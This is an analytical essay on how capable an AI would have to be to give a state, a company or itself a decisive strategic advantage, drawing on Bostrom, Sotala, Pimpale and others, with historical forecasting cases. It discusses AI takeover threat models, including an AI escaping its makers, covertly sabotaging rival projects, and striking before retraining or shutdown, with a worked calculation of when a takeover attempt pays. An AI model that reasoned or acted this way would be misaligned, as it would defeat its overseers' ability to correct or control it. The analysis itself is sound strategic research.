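# Predicting how capable an AI must be to gain a decisive strategic advantage

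## What a decisive strategic advantage is, and why the past supplies no case

A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is a position strong enough to let whoever holds it take control of the whole world. The term comes from writing on artificial intelligence. *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about machines far more intelligent than people, defines it as technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". Money, territory, allies and surprise count as well as technology, so an actor with plenty of them could presumably gain a DSA with a weaker AI.

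Researchers and strategists still disagree about how capable an AI must be to give someone a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). The threshold is the lowest AI capability at which a bid for a DSA would succeed with a stated probability under stated conditions. The holder is whoever would have the advantage, and the holder's rivals are everyone who could resist, together with any AI they have. Nobody has ever held a DSA, so researchers have no past case from which to measure the threshold.

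### From superintelligence to dominance

Bostrom's argument turns on the speed of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. He wanted to know how far ahead of the runner-up the first project would be when it came out the other side. He wrote the rate of improvement as a fraction:

dI/dt = O / R

I is the system's intelligence, O is the skilled effort spent improving it ("optimization power"), and R is how hard the system is to improve ("recalcitrance"). At first, human engineers supply most of O. After what Bostrom called the crossover, the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else combined, and each gain speeds up the next. In the simplest case, R is a constant k, the AI does all the work, and O equals I. Then dI/dt = I/k, and intelligence grows exponentially.

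Under exponential growth, a follower who stays six months behind also stays behind by a constant ratio, and the ratio depends on how fast both projects are moving. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is twice as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. (All this treats intelligence as a single number. Bostrom himself did not think a score would tell anyone what a superintelligence could actually do.)

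Bostrom also gave an example in which he thought the leading project would gain a DSA even though its takeoff overlaps with a competitor's. Each takeoff lasts a year, and the second starts six months after the first. Reaching the crossover takes nine months, and the climb from there to strong superintelligence takes three. The leader therefore finishes in month twelve, three months before the follower reaches the crossover. Bostrom thought this would also give the leader time to disable its competitor. The result depends heavily on the split between nine and three months. If he had divided the year evenly, the follower would have reached the crossover just as the leader finished, and the case for a DSA would be weaker.

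Followers normally close such gaps by copying. Bostrom thought copying might fail this time because a follower who is far enough behind may be unable to use the leader's advances, and because an AI, unlike a company, has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach or bribe.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected that new technologies usually spread. He made the argument in a guest contribution to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book. He argued that a small group with a new technology still does further research more slowly than the rest of the world, and usually earns more by selling or leasing the technology than by hoarding it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he called conceivable but unlikely.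 By the same arithmetic, a project that spends a hundred billion dollars would need a hundredfold jump. Christiano did accept that very fast changes in capability would probably lead to a DSA, especially if they took the world by surprise. So he and Bostrom disagree much more about how likely a fast takeoff is than about what would follow from one.

Grace pointed out that all the copies of an AI could together outproduce the rest of humanity without anyone holding a DSA, because thousands of owners might control the copies and use them for different goals. She thought this was what usually happens with a new technology.

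Even if Bostrom is right that superintelligence would probably be enough, forecasters also need to know how much less would do, and his argument leaves that open. Sotala (2018) argued in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* that an AI might have only the particular abilities a takeover requires, which he called crucial capabilities, and be unremarkable at everything else.

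### Having the advantage, using it, and doing damage without it

Bostrom expected the winner of such a race to be able to form a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines this as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to fend off any threat to its own supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful machine, or a moral code that everyone follows and enforces would all qualify. A DSA is one way to form a singleton, but its holder may choose not to. The United States arguably had this choice while it was the only nuclear power, and it did not use its bombs to rule the world.

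Bostrom listed several things that hold people back in that position. *Superintelligent takeover*, a summary of his argument in the magazine Dialogue Review, gives the simplest one, that people are wary of staking everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. Conspirators also have reason to fear each other. If sixty people out of a hundred can seize power and shut out the other forty, then thirty-five of the sixty can do the same to the remaining twenty-five, and so on. Conquest also kills people and costs money. An AI that acts as a single agent has no fellow conspirators to fear, and it may value the last unit of resources as much as the first.

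A forecast needs separate probabilities for whether an actor could gain a decisive strategic advantage and whether it would try. Someone who sets the capability threshold very high because they think no sane government would dare try is using an answer to the second question to answer the first.

An AI might move against others before it had a DSA. Sotala described two AI systems, each of which could gain a DSA if it prepared for long enough. The longer either one waits, the more likely the other is to strike first, so each has a reason to act early, even with a poor chance of success, if waiting would lower that chance further. In a world with several such systems, failed bids could do terrible harm.

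He coined a weaker term for that kind of danger, major strategic advantage, which he defined as advantages sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. Catastrophic here means serious damage on a global scale and ten million or more deaths. Sotala pointed out that whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war today with ordinary human intelligence. But that person could not rule what was left, since a ruler would have to survive the attack and then keep everyone else from mounting another. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* suggests that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction. Evidence that an AI could help kill millions therefore bears on a major strategic advantage, and a forecaster should hesitate before counting it toward a DSA.

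### Whose advantage it would be

The holder could be a state, a company, a coalition, or an AI system acting for itself, and the AI capability required may differ among them.

A state already has an army, a tax base and perhaps nuclear weapons, so AI has to supply only the rest of what it needs for a DSA. But the state also has to keep the AI obedient, and its rivals may notice the project and attack it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers a US government project that races for superintelligence. It lists seven ways the project could fail, including an insufficient lead, war with other powers, and loss of control over the AI. Failure to turn superintelligence into a DSA is listed separately, so on their account a state could build the most capable AI in the world, keep it obedient,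 and still fail to gain a DSA.

An AI acting for itself starts with no territory or legal standing, and its first opponents are its own developers. But it can prepare in secret and does not have to persuade a cabinet. It may not have to escape confinement either. Sotala noted that owners might release an AI because it makes them money, or might keep it formally confined while nobody in the company dares to go against its advice. In the second case, outsiders would see what looks like a very successful company. Whether the company or the AI holds the advantage depends on which would win a conflict between them.

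Whether the threshold is lower for a state or for an AI is hard to say in general. A state's existing forces lower its threshold, but its need for an AI that is both powerful and obedient raises it, by an amount that depends on how hard such systems are to control. Much of the public argument is about that difficulty. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into camps. Supporters of the "dominance doctrine" expect the first actor to reach superintelligence to gain a DSA. Supporters of the "extinction doctrine" largely agree about the pace and power of the technology but expect the AI to escape its makers' control. A looser group, under the "replacement doctrine", expects AI to take over much of human work without letting any one actor prevail over all the others. This group doubts that a threshold exists within reach, which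 the other two camps take for granted.

### What "no precedent" means

Forecasters like to begin with a base rate, the frequency with which something happened in similar cases. To estimate whether a new railway will run over budget, they can count how many of a few hundred old railways did. The old railways are the reference class, and choosing the reference class takes most of the skill. For a DSA, the natural reference class would be actors who came to dominate the world, with a record of how far ahead of their rivals each one was.

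No empire or alliance has ever ruled the whole world. Bostrom named the League of Nations and the United Nations as the most ambitious attempts so far at even a limited world government, and the members of both kept their own armies. History does contain would-be conquerors who fell short. Each failure suggests that a certain margin of superiority was too small in that period and against those opponents, but none shows how large a margin would have been enough.

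Even that evidence becomes less relevant over time, because whether a technology confers a DSA depends on its setting. According to the EA Forum entry, a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. The future change that most complicates prediction is that rivals will have AI too. Every conqueror on record faced people about as intelligent as his own side, but a future holder may face opponents whose AI is a few months behind and is improving their defences. In that case, the capability needed for a DSA would change as the rivals' capabilities changed.

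History might still supply partial cases. In 2014, Grace included the search for them in her list of open research projects, asking when anyone had gained a DSA "at a smaller scale than the world". One reader suggested the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires. Others replied that epidemics and local allies contributed much to the Spanish victories, and years later someone responded that an AI could recruit local allies too. Either way, the Aztec and Inca empires lacked a secure second strike, which is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an enemy attacks first. Several modern states have one, so they could destroy an enemy's cities even after losing every battle.

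Experts disagree about whether AI could overcome this. Barnett and Scher's example of how a bid for a DSA might fail is a superintelligence that cannot prevent a second strike. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote, expected the military advantage to be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. Past wars can't show which view is right, because nobody has ever tried to disarm a major nuclear power by force.

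The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR), which mapped how the main hypotheses about AI catastrophe depend on one another, called the level of advantage needed for a DSA difficult to anticipate or even measure. A small advantage might be enough if clever manipulation of people would work. Otherwise, a DSA might require control over a large share of the world's resources. MTAIR concluded that the estimate has to span a very wide range. Barnett and Scher included "What intelligence level is needed for this strategic advantage?" among the roughly 400 research questions in their agenda. They asked because, if some specific and fairly modest capability were enough, a project could aim for that and stop, with less risk of building an AI it cannot control.

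### Who relies on an answer

Many people act as if they knew how capable an AI must be to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Advocates of racing assume that the leader can reach that threshold before anyone else does. Aschenbrenner, in his advice to the United States, argued that a lead of only months could be decisive in a rapid takeoff, as in Bostrom's worked example. If the threshold is much higher than these advocates assume, the race would create its dangers without giving the leader a decisive advantage.

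Advocates of deterrence need the threshold to judge when to act against a rival. In the arrangement that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. Barnett and Scher, who discuss a similar arrangement, worry that it stays stable only while states can see into one another's projects. States would also have to agree roughly on what to look for. A state will act too late if it sets the threshold too high, and may attack a project that posed no threat if it sets the threshold too low.

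AI developers set their own capability thresholds, at which they promise extra safeguards. Amadori and colleagues noted that voluntary commitments from Anthropic and OpenAI mention bioweapons and cyberweapons as red lines. Capabilities in these areas could bring about a major strategic advantage, and a company can test for each one separately. A model that crosses one of these lines may be very dangerous and still fall far short of what world domination would require. A model might also help somebody gain a DSA by a route that a test for weapons skills would miss, such as political persuasion.

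## Stating the threshold so that a forecast could be wrong

Almost nothing could disprove the claim that a superintelligent AI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). If a country with such an AI tried to take over the world and failed, the forecaster could say that it had moved too late, or that its rivals' AI was too good. A forecaster can rule out these excuses by specifying six things beforehand: the holder, its resources, its rivals' AI and defences, the time allowed, what counts as success, and the probability of success required.

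### Six things to fix

The same AI would help some holders more than others. When readers of Grace's notes debated whether the first atomic bombs could have given the United States control of the world, Grace found it plausible for the country as a whole but thought any small group inside the project would have struggled. Existing military strength also matters. One reader objected to Christiano's 10,000-fold figure because a billion-dollar team would need to match only a well-chosen part of the world, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, rather than outproduce all of it. Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold jump would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. A government that already commands one of the largest militaries would need a much smaller jump.

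In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the first post in a series on possible routes to a DSA, Govind Pimpale asks what physical resources each route would need. A nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium and a bioweapon requires a laboratory, but a cyberweapon requires only a computer. He also asks about breakout time, which is how long the actor would need to control the AI. A rogue employee might control it for a few hours, and officers staging a coup might control it for a few days. An AI that could gain a DSA for a government over ten years may therefore be useless to the employee.

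A description of the rivals has to cover what they know as well as what they own. A nuclear power can openly threaten people with its weapons. Pimpale contrasts this with capabilities that work only while they stay secret, such as a drone swarm that an AI company hides from its own government, which could neutralize the swarm if it found out.

People also mean different things by winning. Aschenbrenner, in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), suggests that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War, when the coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. But the coalition left Iraq's government in power, so an AI capable of a similar victory might still be far from capable of dominating the world.

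The last thing to specify is the required probability of success. A cautious government might want to be 99% sure before it tried, while someone with nothing to lose might accept a 10% chance.

### The threshold as a conditional number

Call the AI's capability C, and let K stand for everything the forecaster has fixed about the holder, its resources, its rivals, the time and the test of success. If p is the required probability, then

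threshold(p, K) = the lowest C at which P(success | C, K) ≥ p

The vertical bar means "given". Without K and p, the question of how capable the AI must be has no single answer.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that a single score could capture an AI's capability. The rivals' defences also have a score, set so that an attacker with an equal score has an even chance of winning. The defence score covers the rivals' armies and weapons along with their AI, so a gap of zero does not mean that both sides have equally good AI. Let the chance of success follow a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that statisticians often use for yes-or-no outcomes:

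P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/5))

The gap is the attacker's score minus the defence score. The 5 is the scale, which sets how many points it takes to change the odds much. Solving for the gap gives 5 × ln(p/(1 − p)), and the thresholds follow:

| Chance of success required | Gap needed | Threshold if the defence score is 100 | Threshold if the defence score is 115 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 100 | 115 |
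| 90% | 11 | 111 | 126 |
| 99% | 23 | 123 | 138 |

Two forecasters could agree completely about how the chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage rises with capability and still name different thresholds, say 100 and 123, because one sets the threshold at an even chance and the other at near-certainty.

The last column shows what happens if the defenders gain 15 points. An attacker with 111 points, which had a 90% chance before, is now 4 points behind and has a 31% chance, although its AI is as good as it was. The scale is also unknown. If luck played a bigger part in the contest and the scale were 20 instead of 5, an attacker would need a 92-point lead for a 99% chance.

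### Absolute and relative thresholds

An absolute threshold is a fixed level of capability that would give an AI a decisive strategic advantage regardless of its rivals' capabilities, while a relative threshold is the size of the lead it would need over them. Bostrom used both ideas, and *Superintelligence 8* (2014), part of the reading group's notes, summarizes them.

Bostrom's absolute version is the "wise singleton sustainability threshold". An agent passes it if, given patience, good sense about risks to its own survival, and no opponents, it could eventually take over much of the reachable universe. Bostrom thought this threshold was low and that human intelligence is already enough to pass it. Yet no human being or government has a DSA, because they all have opponents. His relative version is a list of "superpowers", including hacking, social manipulation, strategizing and technology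 research. He called an ability a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined abilities of the rest of civilization.

For a DSA, the relative version of the threshold is the useful one, and the case for it does not depend on Bostrom. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that countries should not hurry to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. Advocates of racing, they observe, seem to imagine some capability level N that would give a DSA over anyone with weaker AI, even a rival at level N − 1. They doubt that such a level exists. An actor at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15, even if no level is enough to dominate a rival one level behind.

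The invented curve shows how this could be true. If each level is worth one point, a single step never adds more than five percentage points to the chance of success, but fifteen steps can raise it from 50% to 95%.

In a fast takeoff, the leader might gain 20 points before anyone else could respond, whether in one large step or many small ones. On the same curve, that could raise its chance from 12% to 88%. Pimpale accepts that a fast takeoff could give the first actor technologies otherwise decades away. But he expects systems built like today's large language models, which need lengthy training, to take months or years to become strongly superintelligent, and he thinks several projects might then take off together.

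A forecaster can use the argument about single steps to state the threshold, but it does not show that a DSA is out of reach. The outcome depends on how many points the leader gains before its rivals respond, compared with the scale of the curve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that nobody knows whether any actor could get far enough ahead. One of their reasons for doubt is theft. AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, and only level 5 would keep out a determined and well-resourced state. If rivals keep stealing the leader's AI, the defence score rises along with the attacker's, so building a better model may hardly widen the gap.

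They also argue that a country must stay in control of its AI to hold a DSA, and that a fast takeoff makes losing control more likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government has only an 80% chance of keeping control of any AI strong enough to beat its rivals. Its chance of success then never rises above 80%, however capable the AI becomes, so the 90% threshold does not exist. If losing control becomes more likely as capability grows, the government's chances could even fall as its AI improves. An AI could still gain a DSA for itself, and a government's loss of control may be how that happens.

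### Crucial capabilities

The example so far gives each AI a single score. Sotala's idea of crucial capabilities shows why that could mislead. Sotala argued that an AI would need to excel only in the dimensions of intelligence that count for a takeover, in response to people who sometimes dismiss the danger of superintelligence because intelligence has many dimensions.

He concentrated on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, and assumed that there were others, including some nobody has thought of yet. Many different combinations of abilities could be equally dangerous. For example, a moderately good hacker that is also extremely persuasive might do as well as a brilliant hacker with no social skills. The threshold is therefore the set of combinations that are just sufficient, and no single number describes it.

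Sotala also pointed out that the level an AI needs in a crucial capability depends on the world's defences. For example, how good an AI must be at biological warfare to pose a major risk depends on how well everyone else can defend against it. A country could raise that level by improving its vaccine production or disease surveillance. One of Sotala's readers took this to mean that fixing civilization's general weak points also protects people against AI, because it leaves an AI fewer weak points to exploit.

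The rivals' position can also get worse, because an AI can win partly by holding them back. In one of Sotala's scenarios, a strategy AI at Google writes code that people find hard to understand. The code detects other AI projects and quietly sabotages them until Google dominates the world.

Resources can also shift in the AI's favour. Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) describes three sudden routes to a decisive advantage: an intelligence explosion, in which AIs design ever smarter AIs; a speed explosion, in which machines design ever faster machines; and a hardware overhang, in which a new algorithm suddenly makes use of plentiful computing power. It also describes a gradual route, in which companies and governments hand over one task after another because the AI does it more cheaply. On this route, an AI could pass the threshold while its abilities stayed the same, for example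 when someone gave it control of another power grid.

An AI that starts with a narrow set of abilities may also gain others. Bostrom suggested that an AI with strong research skills could use them to build the social skills it lacked. If the time allowed is a year, a forecaster has to consider the abilities the AI could gain during that year as well as those it has at the start.

### Acting below the threshold

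An AI may try to take over long before it is likely to succeed. Sotala's two competing AIs have a reason to do this because each fears that the other will strike first. How strong that fear must be depends on how much the AI would gain by waiting. Suppose that an AI has a 10% chance of success today and would have a 90% chance in a year if it could still try. If it cares only about success and gets one attempt, it should act today only if it thinks there is more than about an 89% chance that something will stop it from trying later. If waiting a year would raise its chance of success only to 20%, a chance of being stopped above 50% would be enough.

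An AI that waits to attempt a takeover could lose its chance. *Can the AI afford to wait*, a post on the EA Forum, mentions that further training could replace the AI's goal and that developers could abandon the model because a better one appears or because the board has fired the chief executive. *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines an AI at about 70 to 120% of human level whose testers may discard it when they finish. The AI knows that more capable systems are coming and probably won't share its goals, so it has little reason to wait. *A “weak” AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover* reasonably treats a premature attempt as possible, although its author does not think it especially likely that the first AI with goals of its own will be too weak to win reliably.

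*Will an overconfident AGI mistakenly expect to conquer the world* (2023), on the Bayesian Investor blog, suggests that an AI will wrongly believe it can conquer the world before any AI can. It compares such an AI to a child with an IQ of 200 and unusual access to resources. The AI might manipulate public opinion very well, because it can try things and see what works. It would probably be worse at fighting wars, where it can't easily test its ideas about cause and effect.

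Sotala noted that when an AI first defies its makers, it might want only enough freedom to act for itself and to resist other AIs, rather than world domination.

Governments can act early for similar reasons. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could reassure countries that fear American AI. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that a DSA is possible. But a government that expects another country to gain one might attack first, and might even risk nuclear war to avoid being at that country's mercy. Researchers disagree widely about how likely such a war is. Patell and Guest add that a rival would be less tempted to attack if it doubted that a DSA is possible, that the United States is close to one, or that the United States would use one to threaten other countries' survival.

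On the invented curve, an AI that attempts a takeover with a 10% chance of success is 22 points below the 90% threshold. It would therefore be a mistake to infer from a failed attempt that a reliable one was close. The AI might just have been desperate or bad at judging its odds.

### What would count as success

Bostrom's test of success is complete world domination. Patell and Guest use a stricter definition from forthcoming work by Coates, under which the holder can get its preferred outcome in every area of power and keep that position indefinitely. Both definitions describe something extreme, but neither specifies how many governments would have to obey or on which matters, so someone judging a forecast would have little to check.

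Pimpale offers a working definition under which an actor has a DSA if it has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else, without their cooperation, from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues to develop technology itself. He reasons that an actor who could permanently stop all its rivals' attacks and technical progress would eventually dominate the world. The actor could meet this definition years before it took over government functions such as taxation. The definition is easier to apply because an observer can look for something concrete, such as whether the rivals' laboratories are still training better models.

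The requirement of political will is harder to accept. Bostrom separated the ability to dominate from the willingness to do it, but Pimpale combines them because a route an actor would never take is hardly an advantage for that actor. His example is a bioweapon that would kill 99% of humanity and spare a chosen few. A terrorist group might be willing to use it, but a democracy would not.

The example is good, but the definition makes the threshold depend on politics. If a hawkish president replaced a cautious one, the capability needed for a DSA could drop immediately, even if no one's AI or armies had changed. A forecaster can keep what is right in Pimpale's point by specifying which methods the holder would be prepared to use, while treating whether it would make the attempt at all as a separate question.

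A capability threshold should also exclude any DSA that rivals have agreed to. Pimpale says that an enforceable treaty for a joint international AI project, with strong punishments for countries that break it, would give the project's collective leadership a DSA. That may be true, but governments could in principle sign such a treaty without any AI more capable than today's, so a DSA gained this way is little evidence of how capable an AI must be.

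Pimpale's follow-up post, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike*, uses a different test, under which a state has a DSA if it can disable all other states' nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. This is much harder militarily than sabotaging a few laboratories, but the test doesn't specify what the disarmed states do afterwards. An actor might pass one of Pimpale's tests and fail the other, so a forecaster has to choose one.

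### The choice of unit

The remaining problem is how to measure capability, the C in the formula. Researchers already track several numbers, and it would be convenient if one of them would work.

Task length is a popular candidate for stating the threshold. METR, an organization that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, meaning how long skilled people need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. Pimpale cites these horizons as a sign of exponential progress, and they allow comparisons between models years apart. But the measure relies on how long people take, and there is no human time for taking over the world because no one has done it. The 50% success rate is also a problem. If a plan needs ten such tasks in a row, and the AI has an independent 50% chance at each, the whole plan works about once in a thousand attempts. An AI that could retry after a failure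 would do better, but a failure might also alert its opponents. Ordinary test tasks have no opponents who notice what the AI is doing and change their defences.

Another option is a composite index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Such an index hides the crucial capabilities. If it averages ten tests, a model that scores 60 on all of them gets the same index as one that scores 100 on hacking and persuasion and 50 on the other eight, though the second is probably much more dangerous.

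Even a perfect index of intelligence would not measure power. *Superintelligence 8* reports that the computer scientist Ernest Davis raised this objection to Bostrom's claim that a modest increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis pointed out that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. Bostrom's supporters can answer that humans passed some critical point that earlier animals had not reached. Anyone forecasting with the index would then still need a separate argument about where that point lies for AI.

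Research speed-up is the factor by which AI multiplies the pace of AI research. It bears directly on takeoff, and a leader with a high speed-up might pull away from its rivals. But it is a rate of change, so two projects with the same speed-up can have very different capabilities today. It also leaves out most of what it takes to turn an idea into a victory. A tenfold speed-up in AI research would not by itself make factory construction ten times faster. Critics whom Pimpale summarizes also note that a new weapon may need energy and slow physical experiments, may be hard for armies to integrate, and may not work in the field.

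All these numbers can help to predict C, but a better unit for C itself is performance against the defences that the holder would have to beat, measured separately for each crucial capability. Such a score is inherently relative, because it falls when the defenders improve.

### A question that a judge could resolve

The following question is an illustration with invented dates and numbers. It tests for only one crucial capability, hacking, and a fuller version would test for each of the others. It uses the concrete part of Pimpale's definition and does not count success by consent. The advantage must last one year, because no judge can wait to see whether it lasts indefinitely.

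> Suppose that in 2030 the United States government sets out, without other governments' consent, to stop everyone else from training an AI more capable than its own. It starts with the armed forces, factories and budget it had on 1 January 2030. In an independent laboratory's test that month, its best AI broke into at least 80 of 100 replica government networks, each guarded by the best AI on sale or free to download outside the United States. By the end of 2032, will the United States have prevented all such training elsewhere for twelve months in a row, while continuing its own training and with its elected government in control of the AI throughout?

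Three people, named in advance, would decide the outcome by majority vote on the evidence available in mid-2033. They would cancel the question if the government never made the attempt or if its AI scored below 80, and cancellation is by far the most likely outcome. Forecasters would answer the same question for several scores, such as 50, 80 and 95 networks. The lowest score at which a forecaster gives at least a 90% chance of success is their estimate of the 90% threshold. If the United States tried with a score of 80 and failed, the failure would count heavily against anyone who had given a 99% chance of success at that score.

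## How earlier forecasts of decisive weapons turned out

No one has ever gained a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), so even a well-stated question about one may be impossible to answer. In the 1930s and 1940s, British and American experts also had little or no precedent when they estimated how much uranium an atomic bomb would need, how many people German bombers would kill, and how many atomic bombs it would take to defeat the Soviet Union. Enough of their papers survive for historians to see how they reasoned.

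### How much uranium a bomb would need

When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons, each of which may split another nucleus. In a small lump of uranium, most of the neutrons escape through the surface first. The critical mass is the smallest lump that keeps enough neutrons inside to sustain the chain reaction. Scientists had to know the critical mass to judge whether a bomb was practical, but in 1940 nobody had a lump of uranium-235 to test.

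Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, physicists in Birmingham, calculated the critical mass of uranium-235. The British government classed them as enemy aliens but let them study uranium because it seemed less sensitive than radar. According to *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), Frisch wrote the answer, about 600 grams, in large letters and drew a bold frame around it. The true figure for a bare sphere is about 46 kilograms, so their estimate was too low by a factor of nearly 80.

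Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, traces the mistake to the value used for the fission cross-section. The cross-section measures how likely a passing neutron is to split a nucleus and is given in barns, a unit of area. Frisch and Peierls used 10 barns, while the best value today is about 1.2. A measurement from Paris seems to have misled them, because it covered every kind of collision in natural uranium rather than fission alone.

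The formula that physicists at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, used from 1943 shows why one bad input did so much damage. Apart from a correction factor, the critical radius is

r = (π/√3) × 1 / (n × √((ν − 1) × σF × σT))

Here n is the number of atoms in a given volume, ν is the number of neutrons released per fission, σF is the fission cross-section, and σT is a cross-section for all collisions except those that leave a neutron travelling forward. The mass grows with the cube of the radius, so any error in the radius is magnified in the mass. With the correction factor included, Frisch and Peierls's inputs give 0.44 kilograms. Changing only σF, from 10 barns to 1.24, raises the mass to about 68 kilograms. An eightfold error in one input therefore changed the result about 150-fold.

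Better evidence was already in print. Merle Tuve, a physicist in Washington, had published a measurement in 1939 that implied a cross-section of about 0.4 barns. James Chadwick, Britain's leading nuclear physicist (and not the author of the 2021 history), remembered it and realised that 10 barns was far too high. He also suspected that Tuve's value was too low, because it was much smaller than the physical size of the nucleus, about 1.7 barns. He set up a programme at Liverpool to measure the cross-section properly, and the estimates began to move:

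| Date | Source of the estimate | Critical mass of uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | 0.6 kg |
| Summer 1941 | MAUD, the British government's committee on the bomb | 9 kg "most likely", 43 kg "pessimistic" |
| November 1941 | US National Academy of Sciences committee | 2–100 kg |
| February 1942 | Gregory Breit and Robert Oppenheimer | 5 kg |
| March 1943 | Richard Tolman | 30 kg, give or take 15 |
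| April 1943 | Oppenheimer | 60 kg |
| Early 1945 | Robert Serber, from new cross-sections | 66 kg, give or take 14 |
| 1945 | Experiments with enriched uranium | 50.8 kg, give or take 2.5 |
| Today | Computer simulation | 46.4 kg, give or take 1.7 |

The estimates did not improve steadily. Oppenheimer's estimate of 60 kilograms was close only because he overestimated the fission cross-section and underestimated the number of neutrons, and the two errors cancelled. According to Chadwick, Oppenheimer's inputs actually give 77 kilograms. Two years later, after many more measurements, Serber had much better reasons for his estimate of 66 kilograms, but it was slightly further off. The estimates improved decisively when kilograms of enriched uranium reached Los Alamos, because physicists could then study pieces slightly too small to sustain a reaction and extrapolate to the critical mass.

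The ranges were more reliable than the best guesses. The American academy's range of 2 to 100 kilograms included the correct value, and so did the range of 10 to 100 kilograms in an anonymous report to German Army Ordnance in spring 1942. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939–1945* (2016) tentatively attributes that report to Heisenberg, the physicist at the centre of the German work. But Heisenberg gave figures from ten kilograms to several tons on different occasions. When he heard about Hiroshima, he could not believe that the Americans had obtained the two tons he thought they needed.

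An aircraft could carry either 2 or 100 kilograms, so a bomb looked practical anywhere in this fiftyfold range. The uncertainty mattered much more to whoever had to build the factories. In 1941, James Chadwick told American visitors that there was a 99% chance of an explosive reaction if someone could supply pure uranium-235. He stated the main condition for an event that had never happened before, and his forecast came true.

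### How many people bombers would kill

Between the wars, many people in Britain expected the next war to open with a "knock-out blow". *Facing Armageddon* (2008), a talk on the historian Brett Holman's blog Airminded, describes this as a huge fleet of bombers striking London with explosives, fire and poison gas, and killing or injuring hundreds of thousands of people within days. The resulting panic would then force the government to surrender within weeks.

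Officials estimated the casualties by multiplication:

casualties = tons of bombs per day × days of bombing × casualties per ton

The weak point was the number of casualties assumed per ton of bombs. Richard Titmuss traced the figure's origin in "The Expected Consequences", a chapter of his official history of Britain's wartime social policy (1950). In 1924, the Air Staff assumed 50 casualties per ton based on the German raids of 1917 and 1918, which were a small sample. *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015), on the British government's history blog, counts 836 deaths in 52 aeroplane raids over twelve months, 162 of them in a single attack on London.

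By 1937, most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the figure of 50 casualties per ton of bombs had come from, but they went on using it. Each time the Air Staff raised its estimate of the tonnage Germany could drop, the casualty forecast rose in proportion. The forecast got worse after reports from Barcelona in March 1938 gave 3,000 casualties from 42 tons of bombs, because the Air Raid Precautions Department then raised the multiplier to 72.

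The Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated British war planning, assumed in 1937 that sixty days of bombing might kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. The Home Office considered mass burials in lime because it could not see how to get enough timber for coffins. In April 1939, the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms.

The actual toll was far lower. In the UK Parliament's *Enemy bombing raids*, Herbert Morrison, then Home Secretary, gave the official count as 57,468 civilians killed, or missing and believed killed, from the outbreak of war to the end of September 1944. That period includes the Blitz of 1940–41 and more than three years afterwards, yet the count is about a tenth of what the committee had assumed for sixty days. The committee's assumption implied 10,000 deaths a day, but Titmuss put the number killed in the whole of September 1940,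 when the heavy night attacks began, at about 6,700.

*The expected holocaust* (Holman, Airminded, 2008) compares the forecasts with the actual bombing in more detail. Holman combined the official assumptions of about 1938, including 3,500 tons of bombs on London in the first 24 hours, and calculated that 168,000 people would be killed or seriously wounded on the first day and more than two million in two months. He estimated that the predicted attack was about 100 times as intense as the worst month of the Blitz and ten times as devastating as all the wartime bombing of Britain. He acknowledged using the most pessimistic multiplier.

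The forecast of panic had less basis than the forecast of deaths, and Britain did not surrender when the bombing came. Titmuss found almost no sign in thousands of government papers that the fear of collapsing morale was based on anything but instinct. A committee of eminent psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, which on the government's figures meant three or four million cases in six months. The police commissioner asked for some 17,000 regular troops to control the crowds leaving London.

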